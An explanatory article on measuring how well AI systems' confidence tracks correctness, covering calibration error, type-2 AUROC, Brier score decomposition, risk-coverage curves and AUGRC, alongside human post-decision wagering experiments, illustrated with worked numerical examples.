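# How well an AI system's confidence tracks its correctness: calibration, selective prediction and wagering measures

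## Confidence, correctness and the choice to abstain

Many AI systems attach a *confidence* to each answer, a number (here between 0 and 1) meant to express how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, an image classifier labels a photograph "heron" with a probability of 0.93, and a language model answers a question about history and adds that it is 80% sure. A user can accept the answers with high confidence and check the others. The system can also *abstain*, which means withholding an answer whose confidence is too low.

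Both uses depend on two aspects of how confidence relates to correctness. *Calibration* is agreement between the stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. A perfectly calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists study both in people and call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that researchers often confuse the two when interpreting data.

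Meteorologists developed several of the standard measures long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) trace the surge of interest in calibration among machine-learning researchers to a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that the neural networks of the day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of ten years earlier.

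### Where the numbers come from

A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its internal scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the probability of the winning label can serve as the confidence. Language models also produce a probability for each word or word fragment they might write next. Developers can instead prompt the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask it the same question several times with some randomness and count how often the answers agree. They can also train a *confidence head*, a part of the network that turns internal activity into a confidence value. A linear probe is similar but simpler, a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations of a finished model.

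A calibration figure describes a model together with one method of measuring its confidence, and different methods can disagree. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a linear probe in five small open-weight models of the Qwen2.5 family. Raw stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other two. It also varied with the wording of the request. When the researchers asked once for a whole number from 0 to 100 and once for a choice among five verbal labels, the two sets of replies had a rank correlation of 0.13. Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. These models are small and a few years old, but Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, call overconfidence well documented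 in language models generally.

### Two systems, ten questions

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. System A attaches a confidence of 0.70 to every answer. System B's confidences vary. In descending order they are:

| Confidence of B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
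| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

B is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.901 and an accuracy of 0.70. But its four most confident answers are all right, and two of its three mistakes are among its three least confident answers. A's confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help a user guess which three answers are wrong.

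### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually plot calibration in a *reliability diagram*, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident system's points lie below it. When confidences take many different values, each value occurs too rarely to give a meaningful share of correct answers, so researchers first sort the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and plot one point per bin.

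The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin m, take the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, then average these differences with each bin weighted by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into three of ten equal-width bins, each of which includes its upper edge. The top bin holds five answers, four of them right, with a mean confidence of 0.95. The next holds four answers, three of them right, with a mean confidence of 0.865. The wrong answer at 0.80 is the only one in the bin below. Weighted by each bin's share of the answers, the differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.075, 0.046 and 0.080, which add up to an ECE of 0.201. This equals the difference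 between B's overall mean confidence and accuracy because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in all three bins.

With twenty bins, the ECE of the same ten answers becomes 0.253, and with a separate bin for each answer it becomes 0.311. The problem also occurs in larger samples. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted a season of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got three drastically different diagrams. Some methods avoid setting the number of bins by hand. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes smooth ECE, a method by Błasiok and Nakkiran that replaces bins with a moving average and sets its width from the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which chooses the bins automatically by fitting the best curve that never falls as confidence rises.

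No choice of bins helps with System A, though, because its ECE is perfect with all of them. Any system could match that score. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, a developer who replaces the top probability on every input with the classifier's overall accuracy gets an ECE of zero and keeps the accuracy, but loses all the information the probabilities carried about individual cases. If a system is very accurate, the developer can get a low ECE without knowing the accuracy. A system that is right 97% of the time and assigns 0.99 to every answer has an ECE of 0.02, a weakness of the measure that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) also notes.

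An average can also hide poor calibration on particular kinds of question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models in Portuguese and English, found that one model had an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese answers but 0.312 on those about dates and times. ECE tends to come out too high in small groups, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it.

### Measuring discrimination

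The *type-2 AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the system has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

For A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. B has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Four right answers have higher confidence than the mistake at 0.91, six have higher confidence than the one at 0.85, and all seven have higher confidence than the one at 0.80. B's AUROC is therefore 17/21, or 0.81.

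The name comes from signal detection theory. Confidence counts as "high" when it is above a chosen threshold. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers with high confidence, and the type-2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered gives a curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), and the area under it equals the probability just described. "Type 2" means that the measure concerns how well confidence separates the system's own right and wrong answers, whereas the more familiar AUROC concerns how well a system tells two states of the world apart, such as tumour and no tumour.

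The AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.201 from each of B's values leaves it at 17/21. Fleming and Lau recommend the measure as free of bias because a general tendency towards high or low confidence doesn't affect it. It does depend on how good the system is at the task, and a later section covers *metacognitive efficiency*, which corrects for that.

Measured this way, language models' scores vary a good deal with the source of the confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60 for the stated confidence of four models, and between 0.63 and 0.75 for recalibrated output probabilities from the same models. Scores also vary with when the model gives its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models gave before and after solving a problem. For Anthropic's Claude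 Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.79 after solving and 0.50 before, which made the earlier confidence about as informative as System A's.

A confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, using a confidence score that depended only on how easy the question was. The score had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score provides most of the information needed to pass hard questions to a person, but it is useless for picking the best of ten answers to one question because it rates them all the same.

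### The Brier score

The *Brier score* covers both calibration and discrimination in a single number. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

Its main attraction is that it is a *proper scoring rule*: its expected value is best when the reported probability is the one the reporter believes. Say a reporter believes an answer has probability p of being right, and reports c. The expected penalty is

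p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when c = p. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. The rule is *strictly* proper because only the honest report minimizes the average penalty. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reporter gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. Counting errors is proper but not strictly proper, because the result depends only on which side of one half the report falls.

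System A's Brier penalty is 0.09 for each of its seven right answers and 0.49 for each of its three mistakes, which averages 0.210. System B's penalties are very small for its right answers, but its mistakes, made at confidences of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.80, have penalties of 0.83, 0.72 and 0.64. Its average is 0.225. A therefore gets the better Brier score as well as the better ECE, even though its confidence carries no information about which answers to trust.

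This can happen because a proper scoring rule guarantees only that a reporter does best by reporting its own belief, not that the better-informed of two reporters gets the better score. An example from Fleming and Lau shows this more clearly than B does. A person answers 60% of questions correctly, and rates her confidence at 90% for each correct answer and 80% for each error. Her AUROC is 1, the maximum, but her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.240 she would have got by reporting 60% every time.

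To see where B's points go, one can split the score into three parts, a decomposition that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with the same confidence, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is how much the accuracy of those groups varies around the overall accuracy, and it is the term that reflects discrimination. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy times the error rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and is the same for any system with the same overall accuracy.

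With B there is a snag, because no two of its confidences are equal. Each group then holds a single answer, with an accuracy of 0 or 1, and as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows, the split becomes trivial: reliability equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty. Isotonic regression gets round this. Going up B's list from the bottom, it merges neighbours wherever accuracy would otherwise fall, and assigns 0 to the answer at 0.80, one half to the two answers at 0.83 and 0.85, two thirds to the three from 0.88 to 0.91, and 1 to the top four. These recalibrated values have a Brier score of 0.117. The distance from there up to B's actual score is its miscalibration, and the distance up to 0.210 is its discrimination. The parts, rounded, are:

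| System | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.210 | 0.225 |

B loses slightly more through its inflated scale than it gains by sorting its answers. (The fit uses the same ten answers that it scores, so it flatters B; the size of the numbers should not be taken too seriously.)

B's loss is easier to repair than A's. Subtracting 0.201 from all of B's confidences lowers its Brier score to 0.185, well below A's. No such adjustment can separate A's correct answers from its wrong ones, because A gives them all the same confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) makes the general point that developers can often repair calibration after training, while better discrimination typically takes changes to the architecture or the training itself. For example, in *Hallucination-Resistant,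 Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), isotonic regression cut the ECE of a research assistant built on a language model from 0.325 to 0.164, but AURC, a measure of ranking that a later section explains, only moved from 0.079 to 0.076.

Ghosh and colleagues found a contrast similar to that between A and B in real models. They recalibrated all their signals, then compared them on 842 questions, of which the models had answered about 28% correctly. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After recalibration, stated confidence mostly stayed near the average accuracy, as A's does. The Brier score favoured the more informative signal here because recalibration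 had already removed most of the miscalibration that worsens B's score. Choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the worse signal, although agreement takes about ten times as much computation.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Selective prediction* means answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Its two measures are *coverage*, the share of questions answered, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answered.

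With a threshold of 0.92, B answers four questions and gets all of them right, for a coverage of 0.4 and a selective risk of 0. With a threshold of 0.86, it answers seven and gets one wrong, for a coverage of 0.7 and a selective risk of 0.14. A answers every question when the threshold is below 0.70, with a selective risk of 0.30, and answers none when it is 0.70 or above. For a user who can decline answers, B is the better system, whatever its ECE and Brier score.

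Li and Steyvers tested whether people benefit from discrimination in this way. They showed 110 participants clouds of coloured dots and asked which colour was the most common. After a first guess, participants saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence and could change their minds. Four of the assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in their type-2 AUROC. Participants' final accuracy was 67% with an assistant whose AUROC was 0.50, 69% at 0.76, 73% at 0.89 and 78% at 0.99. A fifth assistant was right only 55% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.99, and its users also reached 78%. The confidences were artificial, and participants learned the correct answer after every trial, which gave them an unusually good chance to find out how informative the confidences were. Li and Steyvers's model also implies that the assistant's discrimination makes no difference to a person who is merely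 guessing, because that person has no better option than to follow the assistant every time.

Calibration matters again when a user has to set the threshold in advance. Someone who wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, and who trusts B's stated confidences, will accept the six answers at 0.90 or above, one of which is wrong. The order of B's answers is useful without any correction, but a threshold of 0.90 corresponds to a 90% chance of being right only after someone has recalibrated the confidences. How high to set the threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and experimenters can reproduce that difference in the laboratory by asking people to bet on their own decisions.

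## Betting on one's own decisions

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed *post-decision wagering* in *Nature Neuroscience* to test whether people are aware of what they know. A subject makes a decision, such as whether a pattern appeared on a screen, and then bets a small or large sum that it was correct. She wins the stake if it was and loses it otherwise. The researchers assumed that a person who is aware that her decision is correct will bet the large sum.

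The usual alternative to betting was to ask people what they knew or have them rate their confidence. In *Post-decision wagering*, Persaud (2009) gives two reasons for preferring bets. People have no particular motive to report exactly how confident they feel, and betting money gives them one. They also mean different things by "8 out of 10", whereas to bet they only need to understand how to place one.

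### Three experiments

The first subject was GY, a man with *blindsight*. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they respond to things there more accurately than chance. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes what may be the first experimental study of blindsight, in which Weiskrantz and colleagues asked a patient, DB, to guess where a light had flashed. His eye movements matched its position only weakly, but his finger matched it very clearly when he reached for it. GY can report which way a coloured bar is moving in his blind field, but insists that he is guessing.

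Persaud and colleagues showed GY either a faint grating in his blind field or nothing. He said which it was, then staked the equivalent of one or two dollars on his answer, according to Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet*. The neuroscientist Christof Koch reports in Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness* that GY was right on 70% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, but bet high after only 48% of his correct decisions. At that accuracy, always betting high would have earned him an average of 80 cents per trial, and always betting low only 40. He did bet high when he consciously saw the stimulus. The researchers concluded that he was detecting the grating in his blind field without being aware of it.

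In the second experiment, healthy volunteers memorized strings of letters such as XMTVR. They then learned that the strings followed complicated rules, but not what the rules were, and judged whether new strings followed them too. They staked the equivalent of $2 or $4 on each judgement. They were right 81% of the time, and bet high after 45% of correct judgements and 32% of wrong ones.

These percentages imply that the volunteers were right on about 86% of the judgements they bet high on and 78% of those they bet low on. They earned about $1.85 per string, but would have earned $2.48 by always betting high. Their bets still carried some information about which judgements were right. The type-2 AUROC was 0.57, since with only two levels of confidence it equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. GY's 48% is only a hit rate, and measuring his discrimination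 also requires the rate at which he bet high when wrong.

The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks, two that make money in the long run and two that lose it. Players came to draw mostly from the good decks, but they usually turned over at least 30 cards from those decks before betting heavily on them. When the researchers stopped players at every tenth card to ask what they knew about the game, the delay disappeared. Persaud sees this as one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether players know their own strategy, because detailed questions can create the awareness they are supposed to measure.

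### What one bet reveals

The logic of these bets is easier to see with a *payoff rule* that gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away L points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining. If a subject's answer has probability p of being right, the expected payoff from answering is

p − (1 − p)L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, the expected score for answering is positive when the probability of being correct, p, exceeds L/(1 + L). A subject who maximizes expected points therefore answers only when her confidence exceeds 0.5 if L is 1, 0.75 if L is 3, and 0.9 if L is 9. Her choice shows only whether her confidence is above the threshold. When L is 3, a subject who is 76% sure and a subject who is 99% sure both answer.

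Persaud's bets follow the same rule with L = 1. Raising the stake from one unit to two adds one unit to the winnings if the decision is right and one unit to the loss if it is wrong, so the higher stake is better whenever p is above 0.5. Low bets on correct decisions looked like such strong evidence because even someone who was only 55% sure should have bet high.

But by the same reasoning, anyone who picks the likelier of two answers has a p of at least 0.5, so betting high every time is never worse on average, with or without awareness. Colin Clifford and colleagues raised this objection in 2008. Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, reply that betting high when aware and low when guessing earns just as much, so a subject might do either. They also prove that the method measures awareness only if the subject maximizes expected winnings,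 weighs gains and losses equally, and has no prior expectation about whether the next trial will contain a signal.

People probably don't meet the first of these conditions. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, discuss an experiment by Shields and colleagues in which people could stake one, two or three tokens. Staking two is never better than both alternatives, since anyone with confidence above one half should stake three. People still sometimes staked two, and they were more accurate then than when they staked one. They seem to have used the stakes as a scale for rating their confidence.

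### Loss aversion

The second condition has caused more trouble, because losing a sum of money usually bothers people more than winning the same sum pleases them. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher argued in 2008 that this *loss aversion* could explain low bets. When a subject is purely guessing, the expected winnings are zero at either stake, but a subject who dislikes losing still has a reason to prefer the low one.

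Loss aversion also affects subjects who aren't guessing. Someone who gives losses λ times the weight of gains raises her stake only when p > λ(1 − p), that is, when p > λ/(1 + λ). Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated an average λ of 2.74 among their participants, with a range of 1.94 to 4.53. In this simplified formula, the average raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73. Their model also has curved utilities, which make the threshold rise with the size of the stake. If GY had a λ of 2.74 and knew he was right 70% of the time, but couldn't tell on which trials, he would have bet low on every trial.

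Fleming and Dolan tested the effect directly. Thirteen participants briefly saw a string of four letters, decided whether it was a word, and bet on the decision. The low stake was always 50p, and the high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. To keep this affordable, the researchers paid out on one randomly chosen trial per block. As the high stake rose, participants chose it less often after correct decisions, although they were just as good at telling words from non-words. So the share of correct decisions with a high bet, which the claim about GY relies on, depends partly on the size of the high stake.

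Most of this was a shift in the threshold for betting high. But for the strings hardest to see, the bets also became worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones. Type-2 d′, a measure of discrimination that is zero when bets are unrelated to correctness, fell from 0.91 with the £1 stake to 0.50 with the £10 stake. The loss-aversion model doesn't predict this drop, and Fleming and Dolan don't settle on a cause. The drop means that correcting for a cautious threshold won't always recover the discrimination a subject would have shown with smaller stakes.

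Persaud addresses worries about how people value money by running control trials with the same person. GY's high bets on stimuli he could see, for example, show that he was willing to bet high in general. They don't rule out loss aversion, however, because if he was nearly certain about those stimuli, his confidence would have been above both the 0.5 and 0.73 thresholds. A control with visible stimuli on which he was also right only 70% of the time would be more informative.

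Clifford and colleagues also showed that a model which uses the same sensory evidence for the decision and the bet can reproduce GY's behaviour. Persaud replied that GY would then have used the evidence profitably for the decision but not for the bet, and that this is hard to explain unless GY lacked awareness. Loss aversion seems to explain it, though, because someone who dislikes losing should still choose the likelier answer but may avoid raising the stake, which puts more money at risk.

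Loss aversion may not account for the whole gap between choosing well and betting well. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* measured each player's risk aversion separately and used it to predict bets in a version of the Iowa task. That measure explained only part of the gap. But it was uncorrelated with the risk aversion that players showed in the task itself, so it may have missed some of the caution that affected their bets.

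### Bets without losses

As a remedy, Schurger and Sher suggested letting the subject choose whether her payment depends on the correctness of her decision or on a random event such as a coin flip. Dienes and Seth built an experiment on this idea and called it *no-loss gambling*. After judging a letter string, each participant shuffled two cards, one marked "SWEET" and the other "NO SWEET", and picked one face down. The participant then chose whether to bet on the judgement or the card. Participants won a sweet if the bet succeeded and lost nothing if it failed.

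Betting on the judgement wins with probability p, and betting on the card wins with probability 0.5. Both bets have the same sweet as the prize, so anyone who wants it should bet on the judgement when p > 0.5, however much they dislike risk.

Dienes and Seth compared three groups of students on the same letter-string task. One group bet one or two sweets on each judgement, as in Persaud's design. Another said whether they were guessing or at least somewhat sure, and the third used the cards.

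| Group | Participants | Judgements correct | Low-confidence responses | Correct when confidence was low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One or two sweets | 40 | 65% | 63% | above chance |
| "Guess" or "sure" | 30 | 67% | 46% | above chance |
| Own judgement or card | 30 | 71% | 28% | 58% |

The researchers measured risk aversion by asking participants how much they would pay for a lottery ticket. In the group that staked sweets, the bets of more risk-averse participants distinguished less well between right and wrong judgements (ticket prices and type-2 d′ had a correlation of 0.52). The other two groups showed no significant correlation. Staking sweets also separated right judgements from wrong ones no better than simply asking did, which weakens the original argument that money is the better measure.

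Removing the losses made apparent guesses much rarer, but the effect Persaud and colleagues were looking for remained. When participants preferred a random card to their own judgement, that judgement was still right 58% of the time. In calibration terms, this is underconfidence at the threshold of one half. Dienes and Seth interpret it as knowledge that people don't know they have. That interpretation is stronger here than it was for GY, because the design removes the obvious financial reason for hiding confidence.

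### Recovering the full probability

The card choice still reveals only whether p is above one half. An experimenter can learn more by replacing the card with a lottery that wins with some other probability q. A subject who prefers her own answer to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% lottery has a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7.

*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents the full procedure as a list of a hundred such questions. In each one, the subject chooses between $20 if her answer is right and a lottery with a fixed chance of paying $20, which rises from 1% in the first question to 100% in the last. The experimenter then draws one question at random and pays her according to her choice. A false choice can only hurt her, because it matters only if that question is drawn, and then she gets the option she likes less. To save time,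 she can name the percentage at which she would switch to the lottery, which is her confidence.

The random draw is what keeps the report honest. Say the subject reports r, and the experimenter draws q evenly from between 0 and 1. If q is below r, she wins the prize if her answer is right. Otherwise she plays a lottery that wins with probability q. Her overall chance of winning is

pr + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2

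As with the Brier score, the subject does best by reporting r = p, and the penalty for any other report grows with the square of its distance from p. If p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives a 74.5% chance of the prize, reporting 0.9 gives 72.5%, and reporting 1 gives 70%. Here, though, the penalty is a lower chance of winning a fixed prize, and a higher chance is better for the subject whether or not she dislikes risk.

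Schlag and van der Weele (2013) prove that when the report and the outcome fully determine the payment, no scheme can elicit true probabilities from people who aren't risk-neutral, and that randomizing the rewards solves the problem. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, compared the random-draw method with a plain rating scale and with payments set by a quadratic score. Their 113 participants judged which of two circles contained more dots. The random-draw method gave the confidences closest to what signal detection theory predicted from people's performance.

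The method isn't foolproof. Healy points out that the experimenter must be able to verify the answer before the session ends. He also reports an experiment with Brown in which subjects reported truthfully when each question appeared on its own screen in random order, but not when the whole list was on one screen.

### What Systems A and B earn

Anil Seth argued that no behavioural measure, including betting, can directly measure consciousness. He and Dienes note that simple machine-learning algorithms can learn to bet advantageously without being conscious (a later section describes a small gridworld agent that places bets). The payoffs from an AI system's bets still have a practical use, because they show how useful its confidence is to someone who would be harmed by its errors.

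Systems A and B from the previous section each answered seven of ten questions correctly. A's confidence was 0.70 on every question, and B's ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. A program could compare each confidence with L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and abstain unless the confidence is higher. Loss aversion doesn't affect this comparison, but a language model that reads about the penalty and decides for itself may not follow the rule.

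With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so both systems answer every question and earn (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4 points per question. With L = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so A always abstains and earns 0. B still answers every question and earns (7 − 9)/10 = −0.2, which is worse for its user than a system that never answers.

However, B can use a different threshold. At 0.92, it answers only its four most confident questions, gets them all right, and earns 0.4 points per question even with the higher penalty. Changing the threshold doesn't help A, which can only answer everything for −0.2 or nothing for 0, and its confidence already leads it to answer nothing. The table shows the points per question for three penalties.

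| Penalty L | Threshold L/(1 + L) | A | B | B with its best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The gap between the last two columns is the cost of B's miscalibration, which grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as the penalty rises. The last column depends only on the order of B's answers, so discrimination sets the limit on what a change of threshold can achieve. (Choosing the best threshold with hindsight from ten answers flatters B, of course.)

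Correcting B's average confidence isn't enough to reach that limit. Subtracting 0.201 from every confidence makes the average match B's accuracy, but with L = 3 only the top two answers stay above 0.75, and B earns 0.2. The payoff depends on calibration at the threshold, meaning that the answers above it are right more than 75% of the time and the answers below it are not. The isotonic fit from the previous section gives the top four answers a value of 1 and the next three a value of two thirds, so with L = 3 only the top four are above the threshold, and B earns the full 0.4.

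All of this assumes that someone has already set the penalty for a mistake. A developer who doesn't yet know how much harm a mistake will do can compare systems by their average loss over all possible penalties for abstaining, or by how their error rates change as they answer more of the questions.

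## The risk-coverage curve and the measures proposed in its place

Both comparisons go back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition, in which a machine could decline to read a character. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) recount in *ECUASn* that Chow set one penalty for each wrong answer and another for each rejection. The machine then took whichever decision had the lower expected penalty.

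In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and γ for abstaining. Under Chow's rule, the machine then answers when 1 − c, the chance of a mistake at confidence c, is at most γ. This is equivalent to the betting threshold in the previous section, with γ = 1/(1 + L).

In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that the average cost depends on only two properties of the system, its coverage φ and its selective risk R:

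average cost = Rφ + γ(1 − φ)

System B's threshold of 0.92 gives a coverage of 0.4 with no errors, so if the penalty γ for abstaining is 0.25, the average loss is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The average loss would be 0.30 if the system answered everything and 0.25 if it answered nothing.

A developer can measure R and φ without knowing γ, which is up to the user. The *risk-coverage curve* plots R against φ, with one point for each threshold.

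Geifman and El-Yaniv brought selective prediction to deep neural networks in 2017, and two years later published SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in option to abstain. Researchers often reported a single point on the risk-coverage curve, such as the selective risk at 70% coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider a single point useful for describing a system with a fixed threshold but too narrow for comparing methods in general, because two methods can rank differently at different points. Nadeem and colleagues proposed the area under the accuracy-coverage curve in 2009. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv generalized this to the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which became the most common summary.

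### Computing the AURC

To compute the AURC, sort the answers from most to least confident. Take the first answer, then the first two, and so on up to all N, and calculate the error rate each time. The AURC is the average of these N error rates. For System B they are:

| Answers accepted | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
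| Selective risk | 0 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.300 |

The ten values (the first column stands for four of them) average 0.128.

System A gives every answer the same confidence, so its answers can't be ranked by confidence. If ties are ordered randomly, the expected selective risk is 0.30 at every coverage, and the expected AURC is also 0.30. Any system whose confidence is unrelated to correctness has an expected AURC equal to its error rate.

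With three errors in ten answers, the AURC can range from 0.065, when the errors have the lowest confidence, to 0.629, when they have the highest. The minimum depends on accuracy, so Geifman and colleagues also proposed the excess AURC, which subtracts that minimum from the AURC. B's excess AURC is 0.063. The measure was meant to reflect only how well confidence ranks the answers, but according to Traub and colleagues, later work found that it still depends on accuracy.

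### The weight of one confident mistake

An error in kth place from the top counts towards the selective risk at k answers and at every larger number. Its share of the AURC is therefore

(1/N) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N)

B's errors are in fifth, eighth and tenth place and contribute 0.085, 0.034 and 0.010 to its AURC. An error in first place would contribute 0.293, more than twice B's total.

This matters for small test sets. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained a small network to decide when a group of medical image classifiers should abstain. They report that it reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% across twelve datasets. On head CT scans, it lowered the AURC of a five-member ensemble from 0.0334 to 0.0089. The reported acceptance rates and accuracies are consistent with a test set of 30 scans. If that is the size, a single error on the scan ranked most confident would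 add 0.133 to the AURC, about fifteen times the method's score.

Traub and colleagues object that the AURC gives confident errors so much weight that it can rank a better system below a worse one. For example, a third system, C, also gets seven of ten questions right, but its most confident answer is wrong, the next seven are right, and the last two are wrong. Its AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for A, but its AURC is 0.324, worse than A's 0.30.

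It's hard to see why a user would prefer A. A user of A can accept all of the answers or none. A user of C has the same two options and can also accept the top eight answers, seven of which are right. If a mistake loses 3 points, accepting those eight earns 0.4 points per question, while a user of A can't earn more than 0.

C violates a requirement that Traub and colleagues call monotonicity, which is that the score should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. Their four other requirements are that a measure should reflect both accuracy and ranking, have a ranking part as easy to interpret as the AUROC, work with any confidence score, and work with any way of counting errors. By their assessment, no existing measure met all five.

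They trace the problem to the denominator of the selective risk, which is the number of accepted answers. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know exactly that error rate. For comparing methods, they argue, the relevant quantity is the share of all cases that end in an undetected error. They call this the *generalised risk*:

generalised risk = accepted errors / all questions

For B it is 0 for the first four answers, 0.1 from the fifth to the seventh, 0.2 for the eighth and ninth, and 0.3 for all ten. Each error now raises the curve by 0.1 wherever it occurs, instead of pushing the risk to 100% if it comes first.

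The area under this curve is the AUGRC. Traub and colleagues prove that it depends only on accuracy and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

For B this gives 4/21 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.085, and for A it gives 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.15. C is between them at 0.115. The second term, 0.045, is the best score possible with 70% accuracy, so B's ranking covers 62% of the distance from an uninformative one to a perfect one. (Averaging B's ten generalised risks gives 0.100 instead of 0.085. The formula corresponds to joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero.)

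The AUGRC is also the probability that, when two answers are drawn at random with replacement, the first is wrong and has higher confidence than the second. Ties in confidence count half. The AUGRC ranges from 0 to 0.5, and a later section uses it to score a small gridworld agent.

Under the AUGRC, an error's weight falls in equal steps from the top of the ranking to the bottom. In a test set of 10,000 answers, an error in first place counts about twice as much as an average error under the AUGRC, and almost ten times as much as an average error under the AURC.

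### Changes in the rankings of image classifiers

Traub and colleagues found a real case like C's when they compared two ways of obtaining confidence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. DeepGamblers trains a network with an extra output for abstaining. The other method runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the other method had the better AURC.

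Four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, all among its most confident 27% of answers, caused visible peaks in the selective risk. The researchers found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels among the images behind both methods' most confident errors. At least some of these "errors" may therefore have been correct answers. Test sets usually contain a few wrong labels, and a good classifier is likely to disagree with them confidently, so the resulting errors receive the largest weights in the AURC.

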